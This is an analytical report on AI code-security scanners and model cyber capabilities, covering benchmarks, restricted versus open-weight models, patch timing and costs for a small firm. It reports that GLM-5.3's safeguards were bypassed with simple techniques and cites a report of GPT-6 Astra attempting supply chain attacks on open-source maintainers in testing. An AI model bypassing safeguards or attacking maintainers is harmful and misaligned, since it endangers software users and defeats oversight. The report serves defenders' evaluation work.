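Neither test measured false alarms. A finding that doesn't match the known flaw may be another real one that nobody has reported yet, and somebody would have to check each by hand. In one Airbnb repository, Sonnet missed the known flaw but reported eight findings, which may all be real, about similar pages in the same service.

Pellew and Raza counted false alarms when they ran 15 scanners on 26 deliberately vulnerable Python applications, most of them built for teaching. The applications contained 676 labeled flaws and 120 pieces of code that look dangerous but are safe. Pellew and Raza make one of the scanners, Kolega.Dev, so they are not independent, but they published their data for others to check.

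They combine two numbers into one score. Precision (P) is the share of findings that are real, and recall (R) is the share of real flaws that the scanner finds. The F1 score weights the two equally, and the F3 score gives recall nine times the weight:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F3 = 10PR / (9P + R)

Kolega.Dev came first on F3 with 73.0, ahead of Sonnet 4.6 with 51.7 and Semgrep, the best rule-based tool, with 17.7. Sonnet was ahead of Kolega.Dev on F1, with 60.9 to 52.4. If both scores come from the same counts, solving the two equations gives each tool's precision and recall. About 78 percent of Sonnet's findings were real, and it found about half of the flaws. About 39 percent of Kolega.Dev's findings were real, and it found about 81 percent of the flaws.

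At 30 minutes per finding, checking Sonnet's results would take about 215 hours and yield 337 real flaws. Checking Kolega.Dev's would take about 706 hours and yield 547. Each of the 210 additional flaws would take about 2 hours and 20 minutes of extra checking, so at $100 an hour, using Kolega.Dev is worthwhile only if a missed flaw costs more than about $230. Ordinary business software probably contains far fewer flaws than these teaching applications, so the share of real findings would probably be lower for both scanners.

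*Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026) compared three small open-weight models with Bandit, a rule-based scanner for Python. The models did badly, and each flagged a substantial amount of harmless code. But each model got one request per file, so the results are weak evidence of how well a scanner would do if it read across files and had other agents check the findings.

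### Claims by developers and customers

Anthropic says Claude Security's verification produces fewer false positives and promises a short, ranked list instead of a noisy report. In *Codex Security now in research preview*, OpenAI similarly claims higher-confidence findings and less noise than other AI tools. Neither company gives an error rate with these claims.

Pogorelec quotes a satisfied customer, Nathan Hunstad of the compliance software company Vanta, who said that Claude Security had found logic flaws that none of Vanta's other tools had caught. Hunstad also said that the findings matched the company's priorities better after it wrote its own risk policy into the threat model. His account makes it plausible that the product finds flaws that rule-based tools miss, but he did not say how many of its findings turned out to be wrong.

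OpenAI has been more open about false positives when it needed people to deal with them. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes a project to repair open-source software in which engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits reviewed every finding by hand before sending it to a maintainer. OpenAI explained that frontier models produce many false positives. A small firm that buys a scanner without this kind of review has to check the findings itself.

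No independent test seems to have measured how often Defense Factory or Claude Security raises false alarms or misses flaws, whether Claude Security runs on Mythos or the earlier Opus 4.7. Until one exists, a buyer can use Airbnb's method and scan an old version of its own code from just before a known repair. A firm with only five such repairs won't get a reliable detection rate, but it will learn whether the scanner finds the kind of mistake its programmers make.

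### Attacks that a code scan cannot find

A scanner reads source code, and attackers have other ways in:

| How the attacker gets in | What the code shows | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| An employee's stolen password | Nothing, because the login works as intended | Multi-factor login |
| A misconfigured service, such as a public folder of customer files | Nothing, unless the settings are stored with the code | A review of cloud and network settings |
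| A phishing email with a fake login page | Nothing | Phishing-resistant login and mail filtering |
| An intruder who is already inside | Perhaps the flaw they used, but not their presence | Monitoring and incident response |

OpenAI leaves incident response and malware analysis to Daybreak Blue rather than the plugin, and its developers suggest starting with ordinary ChatGPT for questions about a suspicious log file. Every type of finding Claude Security reports is a fault in code.

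The test results have the same limit. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri left out every vulnerability that Airbnb had fixed without changing application code, and Pellew and Raza excluded faulty configuration. A scanner that found 80 percent of the flaws in the storage firm's website would not protect a manager's work email if the manager used the same password on a shopping site that had been hacked.

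## How large the gap is and how fast it closes

A scanner's findings depend partly on the model it uses, so customers who can't use a restricted model need to know how much one would add. The gap between restricted and public models differs for finding flaws and for exploiting them, and it also depends on whether the public model was tested with its safeguards on. Testers often turn safeguards off to learn what a model can do, but customers without approval never get that version.

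### What CyberGym measures

In April 2026 Anthropic cited the CyberGym benchmark as evidence that Claude Mythos Preview was well ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, the company's best public model. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,507 flaws that programmers had fixed in 188 open-source projects. An AI agent receives the old code and a short description of one flaw, including its approximate location, and has to write an input that triggers it. The input passes if it crashes the old program but not the repaired one.

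CyberGym measures a step between finding a flaw and exploiting it. The agent gets a description that largely gives the flaw away, and it only has to cause a crash. CyberGym also has a version without the description, which is closer to a real search, and one that includes the patch, which imitates an attacker studying a published fix. The usual scores come from the version with only the description.

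The best score in Wang and colleagues' own tests was 22 percent. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts Opus 4.6 at 74 percent and concludes that Mythos Preview essentially saturated the test, scoring about as high as the imperfect tasks allow. Anthropic called the difference between its two models substantial, but the test has too little room at the top to measure how large it is.

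GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, has since reached a similar range. In *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, Ding and Wu (2026) report that it passed 85.3 percent of the tasks. They also found that in 22.4 percent of the tasks, the description, the patch and the program versions did not all match the same flaw. When they counted only inputs that triggered the intended flaw, the score fell to 78.8 percent. In one task, the model triggered a different flaw in the same font software and passed because the repaired version fixed both. Ding and Wu used a language model for much of this checking, so the lower score is an estimate. Finding either flaw would help a defender, but the higher score overstates how well the model finds the flaw a report describes.

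### Tests of exploiting

Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits. On this combined measure, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5, a public OpenAI model from the same month, was about three months ahead. The gap between them was therefore roughly four months of ordinary progress, though the estimates are uncertain, ranging from 3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview and from 1 to 5 for GPT-5.5.

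Harder tests account for much of this difference. *ExploitGym* (2026) contains 898 real flaws in ordinary programs, the Linux kernel and Chrome's JavaScript engine. The agent must use a given flaw to run its own code on the machine. ExploitBench sets a similar task using 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and gives partial credit for intermediate steps. Both benchmarks describe the flaw to the agent in advance, so neither measures how well it finds flaws.

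Public models soon caught up on ExploitBench too. In July 2026 the most capable models managed to run their own code by exploiting 20 of the 41 flaws on average, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by the British and American government institutes that test AI models. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which any customer can buy, later got a perfect score. Customers who buy Astra without vetting still get the standard safeguards.

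The newest scores that Anthropic has published, from November, compare restricted models with a public one whose safeguards were off:

| Model | Who can use it | CyScenarioBench | CVE Rediscovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Approved customers | 76.3 percent | 89.6 percent |
| Claude Opus 5.5, without safeguards | Nobody outside approved tiers | 67.6 percent | 81.3 percent |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Approved customers | 61.7 percent | 78.3 percent |
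| GPT-6 Cyber | Customers OpenAI approves separately | 61 percent | No score |

CyScenarioBench, made by the security company Irregular, measures how often a model completes a whole attack, so it mostly tests exploitation. CVE Rediscovery, judging by its name, tests whether a model can find known flaws again. Each developer's CyScenarioBench score comes from different tasks, so GPT-6 Cyber's score doesn't show that the model is weaker than the Claude models.

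With its safeguards off, Opus 5.5, which Anthropic sells to everyone, beat the restricted Mythos 5.1 on both tests. The gap is even smaller for Fable 5.2, because it and Mythos 5.2 share the same underlying model. By November, then, Anthropic was mainly restricting what people could do with its models. An unapproved customer would score far below 67.6 percent on this kind of work, because Anthropic's filters stopped Opus 5.5 at the first prompt in all 50 attempts at the company's own simulated attacks.

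Tests on real systems, where nobody has planted a flaw, give lower scores. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol on challenges that may require a model to find and exploit a new flaw. Success rose from 14 to 63 percent on easy challenges, from 15 to 30 percent on medium ones and from 17 to 39 percent on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category. Both models are public, so one generation of public releases raised these scores about as much as the restricted models raised the earlier ones.

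### Simulated attacks on a company network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether a model can carry out a whole attack. Its test range The Last Ones simulates a company network of about 20 machines, with a planted 32-step attack route from reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to the network and has to find and exploit weaknesses in running systems one after another, so the range can't measure the two skills separately.

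AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range. These are the results since then:

| Reported | Model | Availability | Full solves | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | Restricted | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| April | Opus 4.6 | Public | None | 16 |
| Spring | GPT-5.5, first test | Public | 2 of 10 | Not given |
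| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | Restricted | 6 of 10 | Not given |
| May | GPT-5.5 | Public | 3 of 10 | Not given |
| July | Kimi K3 | Open-weight | 1 of 10 | 17 |

The May figures come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and GPT-5.5's first result comes from Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In that first test, GPT-5.5 also scored slightly higher than Mythos Preview on separate expert-level tasks, at 71.4 percent to 68.6 percent. Some people concluded that Anthropic had exaggerated. Epoch AI explains that several early comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, while Glasswing members received the stronger version that AISI tested later.

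Ten attempts are too few to rank models with similar scores. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate of about 7 to 65 percent, and six in ten with 26 to 88 percent. The table therefore shows a clear gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, which averaged six fewer steps and never finished, but only a probable gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

By July, four publicly released closed models had solved the range. The most capable did so in six or seven of ten attempts, which equals or slightly exceeds Mythos Preview's result in May. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the US models' safeguards for the July assessment, but customers would get the same models with safeguards on.

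The Last Ones was also easier to attack than a well-run company's network. It had no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI later built Zero Energy, a harder network with no deliberately planted attack path. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both public models, with safeguards off, solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

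According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the simulated firm had single sign-on, a separate workstation for administrators and security software on its machines. The models had no login and had to obtain an administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* adds that the model's fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50. It also reports that AISI had expected no public model to solve the range in 2026.

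Several conditions helped the models. AISI had turned off one of Windows' protections for stored passwords because it did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked patches issued since September. A misconfigured router let the models reach internal servers that should have been inaccessible. Nobody was monitoring the network, so it is unclear whether a security team would have caught them. AISI has not published results for any Mythos model on Zero Energy, the hardest range, so restricted and public models can't be compared directly there.

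### Two models on Firefox

Mozilla used a public model, Opus 4.6, and then a restricted one, Mythos Preview, to find flaws in its Firefox browser. According to Mozilla's counts, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), work with the first led to fixes for 22 flaws in Firefox 148, and work with the second led to fixes for 271 in Firefox 150.

The restricted model found twelve times as many flaws, but much of the difference may come from effort. The 22 flaws came from a two-week project, according to VPN Central's *Claude Mythos helped Mozilla find 271 Firefox vulnerabilities ahead of Firefox 150*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) says the company then built its own system, which ran many copies of a model, each searching one file and proving every suspected flaw with a test that triggers it.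 Mozilla started that system on Opus 4.6 and says the public model found an impressive number of unknown flaws, some of them requiring complex reasoning, but gives no count for that stage.

Mozilla's April figures allow a slightly better comparison. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws that month, including the 271 from Mythos Preview in Firefox 150 and 41 reported by outsiders. It attributed roughly a third of the remaining 111 to Mythos Preview, a third to other models in the same system, and a third to other methods. That makes about 308 for Mythos Preview and 37 for the other models, or about eight to one. But Mozilla presumably gave the new model most of the computing time, so even this ratio is weak evidence of how the models would compare with equal computing time.

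These counts measure how many flaws were found. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity based on the kind of crash they caused, and it generally doesn't build exploits to check. It also says that one such flaw is usually not enough to take over Firefox. The evidence on exploiting Firefox flaws comes from Anthropic's own trial, in which Opus 4.6 almost never produced a working exploit and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The gap in that trial is far larger than any gap the counts of found flaws can support.

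In its core instruction, Mozilla told its models that there was a bug in a certain part of the code and asked them to find it and build a test case. If an unapproved customer gives Fable 5.2 the same instruction, it may search for the bug without building a test case, and the customer's team then has to sort real flaws from false ones by reading.

### Can cheaper models repeat the findings?

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it highlighted several old flaws that people and testing tools had missed for years. According to Epoch AI, the security startup AISLE says some small open-weight models can recognize several of them. AISLE ran its test after Anthropic published the flaws, so it knew which code to show the models. Recognizing a flaw in the right piece of code is much easier than finding it in a whole operating system.

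A defender can show a cheap model every piece of code in turn, which weakens that objection. Mozilla's system did something similar by assigning each copy of the model to one file. The drawback is false alarms. Suppose one file in a 2,000-file program contains a serious flaw, and a weak model finds it but also raises a false alarm on one in five files. At 30 minutes each, a programmer would need 200 hours to check the 400 false alarms. A model that proves its findings before reporting them might cut that to a day.

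Epoch AI similarly thinks that earlier models were already good at finding flaws, and that the advantage of the restricted Mythos Preview is mostly fewer false alarms and better judgment about which flaws matter. Serious flaws recorded by 21 large organizations were 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May, but those organizations were also spending far more on the search, with the help of Anthropic's usage credits.

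The maintainers of the download tool curl had already run several AI scanners on their code before they got a report from Mythos Preview. It found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than the earlier tools. This is the closest thing to a fair comparison of restricted and public tools at finding flaws, and the restricted model added almost nothing. But curl is a single, unusually well-checked program, so the result can't show what the model adds to ordinary code that nobody has scanned.

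### How long the lead lasted

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to Glasswing members on 7 April 2026. Other people caught up at different speeds depending on what they wanted to do:

| What became possible | When | Time after 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, a public model, shows similar skill in AISI's first tests | April | Under a month |
| Anyone can buy a Mythos-class model, Fable 5, with high-risk security work blocked | 9 June | 2 months |
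| An open-weight model, Kimi K3, solves The Last Ones once in ten attempts | July | About 3½ months |
| Enterprise customers can scan their code with Mythos 5 | 21 August | 4½ months |
| Anyone can search their own source code with Fable 5.1 | 1 September | Almost 5 months |
| An open-weight model, GLM-5.3, builds complete exploits | September | Over 5 months |
| Small firms and individuals can apply for a Mythos model | 6 October | 6 months |

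Attackers can use open-weight models without applying for access, so the rows about those models matter most for defenders. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI ran the models on its ranges and on 70 separate tasks, such as reverse engineering and breaking into web applications. On the tasks, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Opus 4.6, released in February. On The Last Ones, one of the ranges, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI trusts the range result less because it comes from fewer tests.

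A lag of four to seven months still leaves a big difference in what a model can do. In February, AISI estimated that the length of the security tasks the best models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. If that pace holds, an open-weight model four months behind the best closed model can complete tasks about 55 percent as long, and one seven months behind can complete tasks about 36 percent as long. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both exceeded the trend, so the difference in task length after April was probably larger.

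AISI warned that its estimate did not show whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview had made. The first evidence, in July, showed no such jump, as Kimi K3 did not manage to run its own code by exploiting any of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench. By the end of September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) concluded that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits without human help. The paper comes from Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu, and had predicted this outcome, but the American institute CAISI had already called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

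Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* rates GLM-5.3 as equal to the closed models of six to seven months earlier. His estimate of the gap is longer than Anthropic's five months because he compares overall scores, while Anthropic asked when a rival would first build complete exploits.

GLM-5.3's safeguards do little to stop attackers. Fasano and colleagues bypassed them in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests using simple techniques, none of which worked on Claude models with safeguards on. The open-weight models also cost less to run. At list prices, AISI's longest runs cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model made much less progress.

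### What a head start is worth

Ordinary firms benefit from the lead through patches to the software they buy, but only if they install those patches before attackers have a model that can exploit the same flaws.

Suppose software makers publish patches at an even rate during a lead of L days, and a firm installs each one p days after it appears. Attackers can exploit none of the flaws until the lead ends and all of them afterward. If p is shorter than L, each flaw is exposed for p²/2L days on average. If p is longer, the average is p − L/2. With AISI's four and seven months, rounded to 120 and 210 days, two firms fare like this:

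| Lead | Patches in place in time, 30-day firm | Patches in place in time, 180-day firm | Average exposure, 30-day firm | Average exposure, 180-day firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 percent | 0 percent | 30 days | 180 days |
| 4 months | 75 percent | 0 percent | 4 days | 120 days |
| 7 months | 86 percent | 14 percent | 2 days | 77 days |

The firm that patches in 30 days gets nearly all the protection a lead can offer. The firm that patches in 180 days avoids more days of exposure, 60 with the shorter lead and 103 with the longer one, but remains exposed for months. It would avoid 150 days by patching in 30 days, even with no lead.

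Firefox 150 came out in April. A firm that took 30 days to install it had the 271 fixes by the end of May, well before GLM-5.3 came out. A firm that took 180 days got them at the end of September or in October, when anyone could download GLM-5.3.

The assumption that attackers can exploit nothing before the lead ends understates the risk to defenders, because attackers can use a published patch to locate the flaw. They then need only the ability to exploit it, and open-weight models now have much of that ability. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 turned Firefox fixes into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, but Mozilla had not yet shipped them, so even users who install every update on the day it arrives would have been exposed for a while.

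For flaws that GLM-5.3 can exploit, the 30-day firm is therefore back in the table's first row, with 30 days of exposure per patch. The lead still applies to flaws that only a restricted model can find, until somebody patches them. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) now advises organizations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, not days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Few small firms can do that for everything they run, so it makes sense to start with systems exposed to the internet and to let browsers update automatically.

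A head start for other companies doesn't protect the storage rental firm's web form. The firm has been able to search the form's code with a Mythos-class model since at least 1 September, and attackers have had GLM-5.3, which is also capable, since about the same time. If the firm's programmer ran the search in the autumn, the firm lost little by being outside Glasswing, because the missing ownership check was never hard to exploit.

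In 2027, open-weight models will probably reach the level that solved the Zero Energy range. Diario TI reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, expects this. Adding AISI's gap of four to seven months to GPT-6.2 Astra's mid-November release gives a date between mid-March and mid-June, though it could be earlier because the older GPT-6 Astra also solved the range. In mid-March, a firm that takes 180 days to patch would still be missing every update published since mid-September 2026.

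## What a small software company can buy and what it costs

Take a 15-person company that sells invoicing software over the web. Eight of its people write code, nobody works on security full time, and the product has grown to about 300,000 lines. In late 2026 the company has six ways to look for flaws in that code, and it can combine them:

| Route | Who can use it | Price | Staff time | What it misses |
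|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public model on a Claude Team plan, with Anthropic's scanner plugin | Any company with two or more seats | From $20 per person per month, plus usage beyond the allowance | Running scans, checking findings | Proof that a flaw is exploitable, when the filters block it |
| Defense Access on the same plan | Companies that pass Anthropic's review | The same seats, plus Mythos usage | The same, plus an application and stricter logins | Full penetration tests, which need a higher tier |
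| Claude Security | Enterprise customers, from 20 seats | $20 per seat per month, plus all usage | Checking findings | Code on networks that Anthropic's servers can't reach |
| Another vendor's scanner on a public model | The vendor's customers | Set by the vendor | Choosing a vendor, checking findings | Depends on the vendor's software |
| Open-source scanners with fixed rules | Anyone | Free | Set-up, sorting many false alarms | Missing checks and other logic flaws |
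| Outside tester | Anyone who can pay | By quote | Agreeing the scope, answering questions | Flaws that programmers add after the test |

### Buying Claude Security

On 22 November 2026, Anthropic still offered Claude Security only to Enterprise customers. Anthropic's *What is the Enterprise plan?* lists a minimum of 20 seats for companies that buy online and 50 for those that buy through the sales team. The invoicing company would therefore pay for five more seats than it has employees.

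In November, two software vendors, Morph and Runbear, reported that Anthropic's Enterprise seat cost $20 a month with annual billing. Twenty seats cost $4,800 a year, including $1,200 for the five empty ones. According to Runbear, seats cost more until late 2025 but came with discounted usage. Now the fee covers only access, and Anthropic charges separately for every token, a fragment of text about four characters long.

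It is unclear which seat type the scanner requires. In October, Anthropic's help page for the scanner listed a "premium seat" for each user as a requirement, but new customers can't buy one. Anthropic's *How am I billed for my Enterprise plan?* explained in November that premium seats belonged to older contracts and that new customers get a single seat type. Anthropic's *Deployment, Configuration, and Adoption Playbook* shows that only premium seats included Claude Code under the older seat-based contracts. The new seat also includes Claude Code, so it should be enough, but the company should get Anthropic to confirm this before paying for a year, because it can't drop seats mid-term.

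A company that buys online also pays for usage in advance. When the balance reaches zero, Claude stops working for everyone until someone with billing rights buys more, so an unexpectedly large scan could leave eight programmers without their usual tool. An administrator can prevent this by setting a separate spending limit for Claude Security.

Anthropic has been giving eligible Enterprise customers up to $25,000 a month in scanning credits for two months, but the offer ends on 31 December 2026. A company that signs up in early December gets at most one month of credits and should run its first full scan before the year ends.

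Defense Factory is harder to budget for, because OpenAI lists no price for it on the Daybreak help page.

### Staying on a Team plan

Anthropic's *What is the Team plan?* lists standard seats at $20 a month and premium seats at $100 a month on annual billing. A premium seat allows five times as much use per session as a standard seat. The plan requires at least two members, and every seat includes Claude Code.

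Claude Code has several security tools, which examine different amounts of code. A free guidance plugin checks code while Claude writes it. Anthropic says the plugin catches problems such as injection, where an attacker's text runs as a command. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Releases Free Claude Code Security Plugin to Catch Vulnerabilities During Coding* reports that it works on all plans. A built-in command makes a single pass over a programmer's current branch, and the Code Review feature examines proposed changes before the team merges them. These tools concentrate on new code, so they could easily miss a flaw from three years ago. For old code, the company needs the Claude Security plugin, which scans the whole codebase.

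The plugin's scans count against the plan's usage limits, which are tight for this kind of work. In *I tried the new Claude Code feature, the locally self-contained vulnerability scanner*, Ikeda (2026) ran the plugin in July on a small personal project with a Team premium seat. The first session reached its limit after about 40 minutes. Two later attempts reached it after about 15 minutes each, partly because Ikeda had cleared the session and lost the earlier work. The scan finished on the fifth attempt, and scanning a second small project then helped use up the weekly limit for every model.

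Ikeda had accidentally left the expensive Fable 5 selected, so a more careful user would get further. But the invoicing company's 300,000 lines would almost certainly exceed a standard seat's allowance, so the company would have to buy extra usage.

Team plans also include monthly API credits, which Anthropic pools across all seats and caps at $500. In its example, three standard and two premium seats provide $260, and another premium seat adds $100, so each standard seat must add $20. Fifteen standard seats would provide $300 a month that the company could spend on scans run through the API.

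With Defense Access, the programmers could use Mythos 5.2 to scan the code and validate findings without moving to an Enterprise plan.

### Estimating the yearly cost

The main costs fit into one formula:

yearly cost = seats × seat price + scans × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) + triage hours × hourly wage

Input tokens are the text a model reads, and output tokens are the text it writes. The hard part is estimating how many tokens a scan uses. If the average line has 40 characters and a token is about four characters, 300,000 lines come to about 3 million tokens.

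Having a model read the code once is cheap. In October, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, with half off for batches of requests that can wait. A programmer who sent each file as a separate request in a batch and got back 300,000 tokens of comments would pay $9. But checking one file at a time would tend to miss flaws that span several files, like the storage firm's.

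A multi-agent scan reads the code many times. Build Fast with AI's *Claude Security Plugin* (2026), a guide from a company that sells AI courses, describes four effort levels. At the second highest, the plugin splits the code into up to 24 components and assigns eight agents to each, two for each of four kinds of flaw, so the agents could read the whole codebase eight times. The plugin then makes two more passes to fill gaps and gives each suspected flaw to three verifiers, at least two of which must confirm it.

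Mapping the code and checking findings require more reading, so suppose that a scan reads the codebase 15 times. That is 45 million input tokens, and 3 million output tokens seems a reasonable allowance for the agents' notes and reports. On Opus 5.5, the scan would cost $180 for input and $60 for output, or $240 in total. Anthropic charges twice as much for Mythos 5.2 ($8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens), so the same scan would cost $480.

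These figures are in line with the few reports of real bills. Build Fast with AI puts large scans at hundreds of dollars, and Valletta Software's *Claude Code Now Red-Teams Your Code Before You Commit* repeats X users' claims of up to $600. Neither shows an invoice, so the true cost could easily be half the estimate or double it. Agents also resend earlier text as they work, which raises the bill but does not multiply it, because Anthropic charges 5 percent of the normal input price for stored text on Opus 5.5.

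Lower effort levels cost less because they examine fewer files. According to Valletta Software, the medium level examines roughly 20, which is about 1 percent of the invoicing company's files if it has 1,500.

For the rest of the formula, suppose the company runs one full scan a month. The first returns 60 findings and each of the other eleven returns ten new ones, which makes 170 in a year. At 30 minutes per finding, triage takes 85 hours, and at $100 an hour it costs $8,500. If the company pays list price for all scanning and everyone has a standard seat, the three main routes compare like this:

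| Yearly cost | Team plan, Opus 5.5 | Team plan with Defense Access, Mythos 5.2 | Enterprise plan, Claude Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seats | 15 × $240 = $3,600 | 15 × $240 = $3,600 | 20 × $240 = $4,800 |
| Scans | 12 × $240 = $2,880 | 12 × $480 = $5,760 | 12 × $480 = $5,760 |
| Triage | 85 × $100 = $8,500 | 85 × $100 = $8,500 | 85 × $100 = $8,500 |
| Total | $14,980 | $17,860 | $19,060 |

Triage is the largest cost in every column, at 45 to 57 percent of the total. The price of the model matters little by comparison. Anthropic listed the previous restricted model, Mythos 5.1, at $10 and $50 per million tokens. Its successor's lower price saves this company $1,440 a year, the cost of about 14 hours of a programmer's time.

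Mythos costs $2,880 more per year than Opus 5.5 in this example. It pays for itself if it saves 29 hours of checking, which means 58 fewer false alarms among the 170 findings, or if it finds a serious flaw that Opus misses. Epoch AI thinks fewer false alarms are the restricted model's main advantage, so the saving is plausible, but the company would have to run both models on its own code to see whether Mythos is worth the extra cost.

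### When scanning costs more than staff

Frequent full scans can make tokens the largest cost. In spring 2026, Anthropic suggested that a weekly scan worked well for many teams. A year of weekly full Mythos scans would cost $24,960, almost three times as much as the triage.

The company can avoid this by scanning everything once and only the changes afterward, as Claude Security has done automatically since October. If a month's changes take a tenth of the tokens of a full scan, eleven months of them cost $528. With the first scan, the total is about $1,000 for the year.

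The formula also omits repairs. If two thirds of the 170 findings are real and each takes two hours to fix and test, repairs add 226 hours and $22,600. That brings staff time to $31,100, and tokens would exceed it only if each monthly scan cost more than about $2,600.

### Everyday use on an Enterprise plan

In the cost table, Enterprise costs only $1,200 more than Defense Access on a Team plan, which is the price of the five empty seats. That difference applies only to a company that uses Claude just for scanning.

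The seat price on a Team plan includes an allowance for everyday programming, but Anthropic bills Enterprise customers for that work by the token. Morph cites Anthropic's estimate that a developer using Claude Code spends an average of $13 per active day. At that rate, eight programmers working 200 days a year would add $20,800 to the Enterprise bill, more than everything in the table combined.

The Team plan would need a larger allowance to match that much use. If the company gave all eight programmers premium seats, its seats would cost $11,280 instead of $3,600. Including the scans and triage, the year's total would then be $25,540 with Defense Access and $39,860 on the Enterprise plan. The difference depends heavily on how much the programmers use Claude, and Enterprise might be cheaper for a company whose programmers hardly use it.

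A company could also keep its Team plan for daily work and buy a separate 20-seat Enterprise plan just for scanning, but it would first have to ask Anthropic whether it may hold both. That would cost $30,340, still $4,800 more than using Mythos through Defense Access. For most companies of this size, applying for Defense Access is the cheaper way to have Mythos read their code. The Enterprise plan makes more sense for a company that wants Anthropic to run the scans and track the repairs.

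### Comparing quotes from other vendors

The vendor of a third-party scanner built on a public model also pays for tokens, but the buyer usually can't see how many the scanner uses. The formula gives a rough benchmark. Monthly Opus 5.5 scans cost the invoicing company $2,880 a year in tokens, so if a vendor quoted $10,000 a year, the other $7,120 would pay for its software, support and profit. To save $7,120 worth of time, the scanner would have to eliminate 71 of the company's 85 hours of triage. That would be hard, so the better reason to buy it would be that it finds flaws the plugin misses. The company can check this before it pays by trying the scanner on an old version of its code.

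Free tools should come first, whatever else the company buys. Suppose an open-source scanner such as Semgrep or Bandit produces 300 warnings and a programmer needs five minutes to deal with each. That takes 25 hours, or $2,500 of labor in the first year. The tools catch some known mistakes that AI models miss, and Anthropic suggests running them as automatic checks when programmers change the code.

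An outside tester attacks the running product, so the test also covers logins, server settings and anything else an attacker can reach. Fees vary widely. At an assumed $1,500 a day, a five-day test would cost $7,500, slightly less than a year of triage. The programmers might spend another day or two preparing a test account and answering questions. The test covers only what the tester gets to in five days, and none of the code written afterward. For a company that handles other businesses' invoices, one test a year is probably worth more than upgrading from Opus to Mythos, because even a perfect code scanner would miss a badly configured server.

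### Malware checks for Claude add-ons

Companies can extend Claude with add-ons called skills and plugins. A skill is a folder of instructions for Claude, often with a script that runs on the user's computer. Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026) reports that Anthropic opened its add-on marketplace to Team customers in February 2026 and began scanning add-ons for malicious code in August, but only for Enterprise customers. It advises everyone else to use skills from trusted sources and to audit the rest thoroughly.

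Attackers do publish malicious add-ons. According to Novaknown, Koi Security examined 2,857 skills on ClawHub, an open marketplace that Anthropic doesn't run, and found that 341 of them, or 12 percent, were malicious. Most of these installed a program that steals passwords on Apple computers. The figure doesn't show how common malicious add-ons are in Anthropic's marketplace.

The advice to audit skills is hard to follow on a Team plan, because administrators can see the names of skills that employees create but not the files, and they have no log of which skill ran. Novaknown compares the restriction to the "SSO tax", the practice of selling single sign-on (central management of staff logins) only with expensive plans. The comparison is a little unfair, since Anthropic includes single sign-on in the Team plan. But it fits the malware check well, because Anthropic has already built the scanner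 and Microsoft scans every extension in the VS Code editor's marketplace for free.

Novaknown emphasizes the 20-seat minimum, which means a ten-person company pays for twice as many seats as it has people. That costs $2,400 a year more than Team seats for ten people. Paying by the token for everyday usage would probably cost the company more than the extra seats.

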